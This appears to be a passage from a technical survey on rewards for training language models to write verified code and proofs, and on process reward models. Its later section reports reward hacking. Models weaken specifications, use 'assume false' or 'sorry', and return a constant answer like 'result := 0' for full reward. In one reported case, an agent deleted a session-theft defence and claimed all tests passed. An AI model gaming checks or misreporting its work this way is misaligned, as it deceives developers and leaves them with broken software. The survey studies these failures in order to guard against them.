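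On annotation repair, however, the pass-or-fail reward did almost as well as the graded one, with 75.2% against 76.7%, a difference of two tasks out of 129. Ma's team attributes the gap in code generation to groups in which every attempt fails, since only the graded reward can rank those attempts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model's average success rate was about the same on both kinds of task. Its failures in code generation may have been concentrated in fewer, harder tasks, or the partial scores may have been more informative there, but the experiment doesn't settle which.

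The team chose the version of each model that did best on the test tasks, which somewhat inflates all the scores. It did this for all three training methods, so the selection is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

A second model also contributed to the 93.5% result. The team first trained a copy of the model on annotation repair and then froze it. During code generation, this specialist replaces the annotations in each submission with its own, and the higher of the two scores counts, so a bad suggestion can't lower the main model's score. Without the specialist, the result was 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof. The pass-or-fail run also used a specialist, trained with the pass-or-fail reward.

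Even with partial credit, only the largest model learned SWE-Proof repair. The 1.7-billion-parameter model never completed a test task, and the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models peaked at between 1.7% and 3.4% and finished at zero. The largest model was still worse than general-purpose models at writing proofs. Under the same conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 95.4% of the DafnyBench repair tasks, against 76.7% for the trained model. The gap was much smaller in code generation, at 97.6% against 93.5%.

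A graded reward can also fail with a different training algorithm. When the team tried a common alternative to GRPO, in which a second network learns to predict the reward, the training reward rose but success on the test tasks fell. The second network had learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to recognise from a program's surface features, but not the partial credit. The model then learned mostly to avoid penalties.

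Most of the training time went to updating the model and generating its attempts, rather than checking proofs. Each of the main runs used 32 GPUs for about a week. Updates took just over half of that time and generation about a third, while the verifier ran mostly in parallel. Each check had a time limit of 30 seconds in Dafny and 90 seconds in Nagini.

### Rewards when the model writes the specification

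Ma's model receives a fixed specification, which someone had to write. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) instead gave their model Dafny code and had it write the specification, along with any annotations the proof needs. They wanted to reduce human work, and cited a project in which two computer scientists spent about 220 hours specifying 50 beginner-level programs.

The first reward had two parts, one for output that compiles and one for a specification that Dafny can prove about the code. The model earned both by leaving out any clause that was hard to prove and writing specifications that were true but weak. The share of outputs that Dafny verified rose, while the share with specifications at least as strong as the reference fell steadily.

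The team then added a *subset reward*, which requires Dafny to prove two further statements:

- the model's precondition allows every input that the reference allows;
- on those inputs, the model's postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

For the absolute-value function in the Dafny guide, the postcondition y ≥ 0 is true of the code, so it earns the reward for verification. It earns no subset reward because it does not imply the reference specification: x = 3 and y = 5 satisfy the postcondition but not the reference. A specification stronger than the reference passes both tests. Adding the subset reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly reduced the share of specifications that Dafny verified.

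Yan and colleagues tested their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on 300 programs that each combined several functions and were harder than those in training. Dafny verified the model's first answer for 14.0% of them, compared with 8.3% for a model that had only supervised training and 2.7% for the Claude model that had written the training specifications.

Those training specifications are the weak point of the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and Dafny confirmed that they were true of the code, but nobody wrote a separate specification for each program by hand. If a reference omits something important, the subset reward doesn't require the model to include it. Given 128 attempts at each test program, the model did produce at least one meaningful postcondition that was not in the reference for about 8% of the programs.

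### Rewards for dividing a proof

Lean gives no fixed list of obligations to count, so partial credit has to come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues reward their model, Goedel-Code-Prover, for how well it breaks a theorem about a program into lemmas. The score is zero if Lean cannot confirm that the lemmas together prove the theorem, or if random testing refutes any lemma. Otherwise, the score depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem.

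Difficulty is measured by the number of logical and programming operators in a statement. In the paper's example, a theorem with 18 operators becomes two lemmas with 7 and 8. The formula uses a smoothed maximum, so both lemmas lower the score. The harder lemma alone would give a score of 1 − 8/18, or 0.56.

This count ignores what the operators mean, but it predicts success well. On Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, when each theorem the system later proved was paired with each one it failed to prove, the proved theorem had the better score in about 90% of pairs. The measure also guides the search for a proof after training.

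Proving the individual lemmas still produces only a pass or a fail. If training simply combines the two rewards, the detailed score for dividing theorems dominates and the model stops improving at finishing proofs. Li and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning only for dividing theorems into lemmas. To maintain the model's skill at proving the lemmas, they trained it to imitate successful proofs, some its own and some from stronger models.

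Reinforcement learning contributed little to the final result. With a search budget of 32 attempts, the model proved 66.1% of the Verina theorems after supervised training alone and 68.8% after supervised training and reinforcement learning. With smaller budgets the gain was between 1.1 and 3.2 points, and the team had the resources for only one training run. Most of the system's success came from its search and from about 432,000 supervised examples generated with stronger models. A score can therefore predict well which proofs will succeed but still add little as a reward, especially if earlier training has already taught the model to do what the score measures.

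### How often models succeed without this training

How much any of these rewards helps depends on how often a model succeeds before training. The broadest baseline comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). "Vericoding" is their name for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. The success rates for Dafny, Verus and Lean given earlier come from this benchmark's 12,504 specifications. Those rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and the best single models solved fewer.

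| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The single-model figures are more useful to a developer, who usually trains one model at a time.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* repeated the test with newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these in 2025. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% in nearly the same set-up with its reasoning turned off, and 60.3% when it could reason before answering, search Lean's mathematics library and build on its earlier attempts over ten calls. Much of Lean's apparent difficulty in 2025 therefore came from the test's set-up.

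Dafny results show the same trend. On the original DafnyBench task, which requires only the proof annotations, the best score rose from 68% in 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. *AxDafny* (2026), an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, verified 92.7% of the 782 programs. For Verus, the newer results come from a different benchmark, which requires proofs about code from real projects. *SeVerus* (2026) reports that the best agent solved more than 80% of the 849 tasks.

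Success rates like these include some proofs of the wrong thing. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language. Such tasks do more harm in training than in evaluation, because a model can learn to look for them. After Tan removed weak tasks from a Dafny dataset and trained an open model on the rest with GRPO, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

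Stronger starting models change which tasks are worth training on. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on a task almost never fails all eight attempts in a group, so a pass-or-fail reward gives it plenty to learn from. At 93%, all eight attempts succeed more than half the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. In code generation every complete proof earns the same score, so partial credit doesn't help either, and the developer needs harder specifications.

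## Feedback on single steps and step labels for reward models

A reward for a whole output penalises the sound steps in a rejected proof along with the mistake, but checkers often report enough to distinguish the sound steps from the faulty one. A compiler prints the line number of an error, Lean marks the tactic that failed, and a solver can test one inference at a time. Researchers have used this information to reward the parts of a formal output separately and to label steps for process reward models, which are learned models that score each step of a solution and can handle steps written in ordinary prose.

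### From an error report to a reward for each token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024), in *RLSF*, give each token its own reward. Their training loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a response in a formal language.
2. A tool analyses the response and returns a report of its errors.
3. A reward function turns the report into a list of numbers, one for each token.
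4. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the model.

The tool must tie errors to particular lines, words or characters. Jha's team says solvers and provers would qualify, but its experiments used a compiler, a chemistry program and an algebra program.

In the first experiment, models translated descriptions of programs into C++. Tokens on a line with a compiler error earned 0, and all other tokens earned 1 + r, where r is the share of tests that the program passed. If the only error is a misspelt variable on line 3, the tokens on that line earn 0 and the rest earn 1, because a program that doesn't compile passes no tests. If the program compiles and passes 6 of 10 tests, every token earns 1.6. The reward therefore locates only the errors that the compiler finds. A wrong formula that compiles lowers the reward for every token.

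The table gives the average share of tests passed.

| Model | Supervised training only | With a yes-or-no reward | With a reward for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma, 2 billion parameters | 9.9% | 24.7% | 41.3% |
| Stable Code, 3 billion | 10.8% | 10.9% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 1.9% | 8.1% | 25.9% |

The comparison changes two things at once. The yes-or-no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the token reward also included the test results. A model trained on test results should pass more tests, even without feedback on which line was wrong.

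The chemistry experiments are more informative because both rewards tested the same requirements. The models wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the chemistry program could identify a faulty character, such as one that opens a ring and never closes it. When a model had to predict the product of a reaction, the reward function also penalised any atom absent from the starting materials. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model predicted the exact product 10.4% of the time with the yes-or-no reward and 21.3% with the token reward. For Meta's smaller Galactica model, the figures were 11.7% and 19.8%.

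The largest difference was on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Llama 2 solved 1% of the puzzles after training with a yes-or-no reward and 26% after training with token rewards. All these models are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the gaps in score between the rewards suggest that locating an error helps most when a model rarely succeeds.

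### Rewards for Lean tactics

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, apply the same idea to proofs. The model writes a group of complete proofs of one theorem, and Lean checks each one. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. The later tactics get the lower score even if Lean accepts them individually, because the model wrote them to continue an invalid proof.

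Each tactic then gets its own advantage:

tactic advantage = tactic score − share of the group's proofs that Lean accepted.

Kim and Yun add this to the ordinary GRPO advantage only at the first token of the tactic. This token usually belongs to the tactic's name, which determines what kind of step the proof takes next.

Suppose Lean accepts one of four proofs. The share accepted is 0.25, and the advantages are as follows.

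| Tactic | GRPO advantage | Tactic advantage | Total at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | 1.73 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a rejected proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Training still lowers the probability of a sound tactic in a rejected proof, almost as much as that of a faulty one. The method makes a clearer difference when Lean rejects all four proofs. Plain GRPO then provides no training signal, while the method gives tactics an advantage of −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 after it, so training discourages the faulty tactics more.

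The gains were small. With 64 attempts at each MiniF2F problem, a 7-billion-parameter prover called STP-Lean proved 56.7% before this training, 57.9% after training with whole-proof rewards and 59.2% with tactic rewards added. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems, it stayed at about 19%. Adding tactic rewards raised a second prover's scores by 0.4 to 1.0 points over whole-proof rewards alone.

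It is also unclear how much of this comes from locating the error. Kim and Yun tested a variant that gave every tactic in a rejected proof the same score. It did slightly better than their main method on MiniF2F with 32 attempts (57.7% against 57.1%), slightly worse with 64 (58.7% against 59.2%), and about one point worse on ProofNet. Which tokens received the reward mattered at least as much. Spreading the tactic advantage over all of a tactic's tokens lowered the MiniF2F result with 64 attempts to 57.8%.

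Tactic rewards alone left STP-Lean at 56.8%, about where it started. Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic may not bring the proof closer to completion. The earlier experiment with preference pairs of tactics had the same problem.

### Human and sampled labels

Compilers and Lean can only read formal languages, but language models do most of their reasoning in prose. A process reward model can score prose, but it has to learn from labelled steps. It takes the problem and the solution so far and gives a probability p that the next step is correct. The training loss is −log p for a step labelled correct and −log(1 − p) for one labelled incorrect. If the model gives a step a 90% chance of being correct, the loss is 0.11 if the step is labelled correct and 2.30 if it is labelled incorrect.

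People can label the steps. PRM800K, the best-known collection of such labels, has about 800,000 for solutions to mathematics problems. Like other human labels, these are expensive, and annotators disagree about them. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that 30% of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench, a test of error detection in mathematics, were discarded because agreement was too low. Labels also usually stop at the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that it can be ambiguous whether a step is correct once an earlier one is wrong.

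A common automatic method has a language model continue the solution several times from a given step, and labels the step with the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations reach it, the step scores 0.75. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. The labels are noisy because the model can recover from a wrong step or make a new mistake after a right one. According to the survey of training signals by Yang and colleagues, automatic labels can be worse than the judgements of people or language models, but filtering for agreement between methods makes them more reliable.

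### Step labels from Z3 and Isabelle

Kamoi's team replaced both methods with formal checks in a system called FoVer. One of its examples has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The task is to determine whether C follows. A model answers in two steps:

1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

The solver checks each step by searching for a counterexample. For step 1, a counterexample would need A to be true and B to be false, which contradicts "A implies B", so the step is correct. For step 2, the solver finds a counterexample in which A and B are true and C is false. The step is incorrect because it cites the wrong premise. It would have passed if it had cited "B implies C".

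C follows from the three premises, so the model's final answer is right. A sampled label would probably mark step 2 as correct because continuations from it would reach that answer, whereas the solver checks whether the step's inference is valid.

FoVer checks each step on the assumption that the earlier ones are correct, so it can label a step as sound even when it follows a false one. The approach fails for arguments that introduce a temporary assumption and never remove it. For example, a solution could assume what it had to prove and then "derive" it in a step that is valid on its own. Kamoi and colleagues left out problems that need temporary assumptions, including proofs by contradiction, and suggest adding a check of the whole solution to cover them.

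The solver Z3 labeled 20,000 steps in logic problems, and the proof assistant Isabelle labeled another 20,000 in formal proofs about school-level word problems. Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To test a later step, the labeling program marks every other step with "sorry", a command that makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof, and reruns Isabelle.

Z3 processed the logic data in less than ten minutes. Isabelle took about three seconds per step, so 20,000 steps would take about 17 hours in one process, or 25 minutes across the 40 processes the team ran. Neither tool needs a graphics processor, and labelling a finished solution takes no further calls to a language model.

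The process reward model receives these problems and solutions in formal notation. A small language model translated the word problems into Isabelle, and some translations may be wrong, but the labels are still correct for the text the reward model is given. FoVer thus avoids much of the difficulty of faithful translation. However, it relies on the reward model to apply what it learns from formal notation to prose.

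### Transfer from formal steps to prose

FoVer's training improved error detection on ProcessBench, whose solutions are in prose and have human labels. AUROC rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. Both models also improved on the olympiad-level problems, although the Isabelle training data came from much easier ones. The untrained models had only a written instruction, so some of the gain could come from learning the scoring task.

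Kamoi and colleagues suggest that the skill transfers because a process reward model always produces the same kind of output, "correct" or "incorrect", whether it reads symbols or prose. Training a model to write formal logic changes the style of its output much more, and earlier attempts to improve general reasoning that way had limited success.

They then compared reward models trained on different labels. A language model wrote seven answers to each question. Each reward model scored each answer by its weakest step and selected the answer with the highest score. The tests covered subjects that were not in any reward model's training data: whether one sentence follows from another (language inference), three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard about schedules, moving objects and sorting words, and general questions without mathematics (MMLU-Pro-NoMath). The table gives the share of selected answers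 that were right.

| Test | Qwen without extra training | Formal labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 58.4% | 58.4% | 56.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.7% | 70.7% | 67.1% |
| MMLU-Pro-NoMath | 58.0% | 60.4% | 62.0% |

The model trained on formal labels scored higher than the one trained on human labels on two of the three tests, but on those two the human-label model also did worse than Qwen with no extra training (first column). The formal-label model did about the same as the untrained Qwen or slightly better on those tests. None of its differences from the untrained Qwen were statistically significant, and its deficit on MMLU-Pro-NoMath was four questions out of 250.

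The comparison also cannot show which labels are better, because the models were trained on different tasks. The human labels came from PRM800K, which covers competition mathematics, and the formal labels came from logic and simple arithmetic proofs. Training on logic may help a model more in judging whether one sentence follows from another, whoever supplies the labels. The human-label model also appears to have started from a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, which could have weakened it on other subjects. A fair test would have people and a checker label the same solutions, then train two copies of the same model, one on each set of labels.

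The evidence for formal labels is stronger with Llama. FoVer raised Llama's score from 47.8% to 55.6% on language inference and from 74.0% to 80.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, and on both tests it beat two Llama models trained on sampled labels. Llama's score on MMLU-Pro-NoMath fell by two points. Training the newer Qwen 3 4B on the same data raised its average over five tests by only 0.7 points, so stronger models may gain less from these simple problems.

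Formal training can also make a model too strict. One problem asks for the whole number x for which x/7 lies between 3/5 and 7/9. A step in one solution puts x between 4.2 and 245/45, and rounds 245/45 to 5.44. The answer is 5 with or without the rounding. Llama gave this step a score of 1.00 before FoVer training and 0.68 after it. In a formal proof, 245/45 = 5.44 is false, and the model had learned to apply that standard to prose, where most people would accept the step.

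### Lean labels against human labels

A later experiment keeps the model and training method fixed and changes only the data. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in numbered steps, each a sentence of prose with a matching piece of Lean. The models did not receive Lean's output, so they could not repair their mistakes. Lean then checked each proof. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failed step and all later steps were labelled "incorrect". The dataset contains 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, and the reward model receives only the prose.

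Lean can reject a step because of its syntax even when the mathematics is right. The team therefore used a second call to a language model to classify each error as mathematical or not, based on the error message. This call could also repair a syntax error once. The team kept a failed proof only if its first error was classed as mathematical.

The reward model writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. It trains with GRPO, and for a proof that contains an error its reward is

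0.7 × (share of correct steps it accepts) × (share of incorrect steps it rejects) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right.

If the last two of six steps are wrong and the model rejects only the sixth, it has accepted all of the correct steps and rejected half of the wrong ones, so it earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Multiplying these two shares stops the model from earning credit for its step labels by giving every step the same label.

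Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on these labels and another on PRM800K, each for 500 updates. The tests use different scoring methods, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
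| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench was made by the same process as the Lean training data, so the other four tests are better evidence. Lean labels do better than human labels on three of them. On the fourth, ProcessBench, human labels score 8.1 points higher, and Lean labels barely improve on the untrained model. ProcessBench uses short solutions like those in PRM800K, and it counts a missing justification as an error only if the gap makes the solution invalid. Lean rejects any step that its formal version doesn't justify, so this may be another case where the formal standard is stricter than the human one.

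This is a closer comparison than FoVer's, but the two models were still trained on different kinds of solutions. The Lean data consists of full proofs, which resemble the material in Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. Lafuente-Mercado's team didn't train a model on the same proofs with labels from another source, so the advantage could come from the proofs rather than the labels.

An audit also found many doubtful labels. Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs from the data before the final filtering, without seeing the labels. It disputed the label on only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Most of the disputed errors were problems with the Lean code, and the team removed the categories they came from. In each of the two largest remaining categories, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound. The auditor can be wrong too,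 but such disagreements are expected because a failed Lean proof doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. A language model judges how to sort the failures, so the "incorrect" labels are only partly based on formal verification.

The practical benefit was small when the models had to choose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem. The Lean-trained model chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the human-trained model and 32.4% for random choice. Larger commercial models with no special training for the task judge olympiad proofs much better, and four of them scored between 80.7 and 85.4 on IMO-GradingBench.

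### VeriBound's theory of transfer

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain why a model trained on FoVer's formal labels should work on other tasks. Their main result is an upper limit on its expected error:

error on new tasks ≤ error on the training data + Δ + D + 2DL + a sampling term.

Δ is the share of formal labels that are wrong. L measures how sharply the model's score can change when a step changes slightly. The sampling term shrinks as the training data grows. D is the total variation distance between the steps in the training data and the new steps. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of steps. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same step.

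Suppose the training error is 5%, every label is right, D is 0.1 and L is 1. The limit is then 5% + 10% + 20% = 35%, plus the sampling term. If D is 0.3 instead, the limit is 95%, plus the sampling term.

For the transfer that FoVer achieved, D should be close to 1, because nearly all of its training steps are in formal notation and nearly all of the test steps are in English. The limit on the error rate is then above 100%, which any error rate would satisfy, so it doesn't explain why the transfer worked. Rahman and Alsharari report results for values of D from 0.05 to 0.30, but they don't explain how logic formulas and English prose could be that close. They also report an accuracy of 78.6% and an error of 8.2% for the same result, without saying why the two don't add up to 100%.

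The definition of D covers only the steps, not what counts as correct. This matters because the formal label and the human label can differ for the same step, as in the rounding example. A useful theory would have to identify what a formal inference and its English counterpart have in common, and measure distance in those terms. *VeriBound* assumes that the tasks are close instead of explaining why they are.

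### Typed checks on the steps of a program

Many tasks outside mathematics have steps that a program can partly check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) builds a program around a language model without changing the model itself. The program combines small components, some of which are ordinary code and others fine-tuned language models. Each component declares the types of data it accepts and returns, such as text or a list of function calls, and a contract that its output must satisfy.

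The types help determine how the components fit together. Suppose the program must end with a list of function calls. One component turns a single task into a single call, so the layer before it must supply a list of tasks. Another component produces such a list from the user's text. The search works backwards in this way from the required output, tries the resulting programs on examples and keeps those with the lowest error. A broken contract shows which component to retrain.

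Some contracts are exact. A component that orders tasks must return every task once and place each after the tasks it depends on, and a program can check both conditions completely. Other contracts cover only part of what matters. For a component that expands terms in a request using a fixed dictionary, a program can confirm that all the original words remain and that every addition comes from the dictionary, but not that the component expanded the right terms.

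Bhat reports that the method raised Gemma 12B's average over three customer-service tests and one programming test from 21.6% to 63.9%. Much of this gain may come from the added models, since the component that writes code is a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters, more than twice the size of Gemma. With the method, all five base models scored between 77.5% and 85.0% on the programming test, compared with between 28.7% and 67.9% without it.

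Bhat also tested how much the types contribute. Programs chosen at random from those with matching types had a median accuracy of 17.5%, compared with 65.6% for programs found by the full search. Both groups passed the same type checks, so the difference came from scoring candidates against known answers. Bhat estimates that about 10²⁷ four-layer programs have matching types, and most are presumably useless. Bhat therefore uses "verification" to mean contract checks plus testing, and does not claim that the programs are formally correct.

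## How a model can pass the check without doing the task

Whether the reward covers a whole program, a tactic or a single step, training pushes a model towards whatever the checker accepts. A model can earn acceptance without doing the task in three ways:

- It can change the specification. If the task is to sort an array, the model can replace the postcondition "the array is sorted" with "true", or add a precondition that the array is empty.
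- It can assume what it should prove. In Dafny, the command "assume false" makes every later statement provable. In Lean, "sorry" fills any gap in a proof.
- It can satisfy a specification that is too weak. The specification is unchanged and the proof is valid, but the specification doesn't describe the task.

The integrity audit by Ma and colleagues checks for changed specifications and forbidden commands, but it can't detect a weak specification, such as the driving rules that a car can mostly satisfy by never moving.

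### Full reward for a constant answer

Tan found that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited weak specifications even though the training setup guarded against changed specifications and forbidden commands. The model trained on 618 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and Tan kept another 265 for testing. Each task had an English description, a Dafny specification and an empty function body to fill in.

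The model made eight attempts at each training task. An attempt scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if its preconditions or postconditions differed from the originals in anything but spacing, or if it contained a command such as "assume false".

The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Some of this was partial credit for compiling, but even if every program that failed verification had compiled, Dafny must have verified at least 53% of the answers at the peak.

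Tan then read the saved answers to five test tasks. During training, they had become short and nearly identical from one checkpoint to the next. The postcondition for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be at least 0. The model's whole program was "result := 0", and it earned full reward. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification defined a helper function that computes a × b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal its output, so the model called the helper.

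Tan calls both cases *specification hacking*, but they do different kinds of harm. The Cowbell program is a false acceptance because it gives wrong answers to the problem in the description. The farm program returns exactly what the helper computes, so its answers are correct if the helper is right. But it harms training, because the model earns full reward for copying a name from the prompt and gets no practice in working out a solution.

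Five tasks are too few to estimate how common such answers were, and Tan presents them as a diagnosis rather than a count. The thesis does define a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that change the specification or use a forbidden command, but "result := 0" does neither, so it counts as a genuine success.

Tan then filtered the data, and the results give some indication of how widespread the problem was. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on how well the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and tolerated a little leakage. This left 1,149 tasks, or 49%. Only 29% of the APPS tasks survived, compared with 66% of those from DafnyBench. These figures suggest that the first run had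 trained on some of the benchmark's weakest tasks, but they don't measure how many specifications were faulty, because the filter also removed tasks that were merely easy and the ratings may contain mistakes.

Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. The 7-billion-parameter model's average test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A model whose programs always compiled but never passed verification would earn 0.1, so very few of the final model's programs may have passed.

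The increase from 9.7% to 31.1% mentioned earlier compares the result with this final reward to the result of a different system. That system used a 30-billion-parameter model, which had up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. It verified 5.4% of the test tasks before training and 31.1% afterwards. Tan warns that the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show what the error messages contributed.

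### Frozen statements and permitted axioms

A list of permitted assumptions is safer than a list of forbidden commands, which may be incomplete. Lean makes it practical to use a list of permitted assumptions because it can print every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that a finished proof depends on.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, use such a list in EasyProver, an agent built on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. They freeze the Lean file up to and including the theorem statement, so the model can change only the proof. A separate program, Lean Comparator, then accepts or rejects the finished file, regardless of whether the agent reported success or a step worked during the search.

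Comparator takes a challenge file, which contains the theorem without a real proof, and a solution file, which contains the model's proof. The sample settings in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, an entry in an index of open-source software, permit three standard Lean axioms. One of them allows a proof to choose an element from any nonempty collection. If a model's proof relies on an added axiom stating that the theorem is true, Comparator rejects the proof because that axiom isn't on the list, whatever the model named it.

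According to Lean's documentation, a successful Comparator check guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel. This assumes that the kernel is correct and that the solution cannot escape Comparator's sandbox.

Comparator checks whether the model proved the theorem in the challenge file, but not whether that theorem fully describes the task. If the theorem states only that a program's result is at least 0, a proof of that statement passes.

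When a model also writes the specifications, it could choose ones that are easy to prove. Ganguly's team therefore separates the two jobs. One agent writes Rust solutions to programming problems, and a tool translates them into Lean. A second agent writes statements about the translated programs, some meant to be true and others false. EasyProver then tries to prove each statement or its negation. The process produced 11,533 statements about 2,045 programs. In a sample of 2,000 statements, EasyProver proved 1,054 within 30 minutes each.

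Trying to prove the negation can expose a statement that is false by mistake, but not a weak one, because a weak statement is true. Ganguly and colleagues filter out trivial and vacuous statements, but many weak ones are neither. They also suggest rewarding the statement-writing agent when a statement turns out true or false as requested. They haven't tested this reward, and an agent could probably earn it with weak true statements, as the model in *Re:Form* did when its reward required only that Dafny verify its specifications.

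### Proving that a task is defective

A task can also push a model towards cheating when its description and tests contradict each other. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), an agent was explicitly asked to preserve a defence against the theft of login sessions, but a test had been altered to fail if the defence was present. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

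SpecGuard tries to prove such a conflict before any agent attempts the task, so a developer could also use it to screen tasks before training. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended output for each input.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third agent matches the inputs and outputs of the tests to those of the function.
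4. Lean evaluates the function on the test inputs. If an output differs from what a test demands, Lean can prove that any program that agrees with the function must fail that test.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and compared SpecGuard with a language model that judged each task directly. SpecGuard and the direct judge both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

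| Result | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% (51.1% with a Lean proof) | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on the unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard wrongly reported "no conflict" far less often than the judge, but it didn't find more conflicts. It returned "inconclusive" on many of the difficult tasks, while the judge always gave a definite answer. With Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts. It also found nine of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public software projects, and proved eight of them.

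A Lean proof of a conflict applies only to the translations, which may be wrong. When people audited 60 of the proofs, they judged 52 faithful to the original task. False alarms can also outnumber real conflicts when conflicts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 training tasks are conflicted, the rates in the table imply that SpecGuard would flag about 29 of them along with 57 sound tasks. A developer with plenty of tasks could discard every flagged task, but one with a small dataset would have to read them.

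SpecGuard looks for tasks that no program can satisfy, whereas a weak specification allows too many programs. SpecGuard would find no conflict in Cowbell Packing, because the correct answer is also at least 0. Developers could catch the crudest weak specifications by submitting a few constant answers to every task before training and inspecting each task that accepts one.

### The arithmetic of random errors

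Some errors have nothing to do with a defective task, such as when a correct program times out. To see how errors like this affect training, let a and b be the false acceptance and false rejection rates (p and q in the opening section), and let p now be the probability that the model's attempt is correct. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the expected reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

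As long as a + b is below 1, a model that succeeds more often also gets more reward. The table compares models that succeed 30% and 60% of the time.

| False acceptance rate a | False rejection rate b | Expected reward at p = 0.3 | Expected reward at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In the second row, the errors shrink the difference between the models but don't change their order. In the third row, the reward gives no information about which model is better, and in the last row, the worse model gets the higher reward.

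Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, the average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by (1 − a − b)/σ. In their simplified model of training, p then changes at the rate

η × (1 − a − b)/σ × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of each update. If a + b is below 1, p keeps rising towards 1, and errors only slow it down. If a + b is above 1, p falls towards 0.

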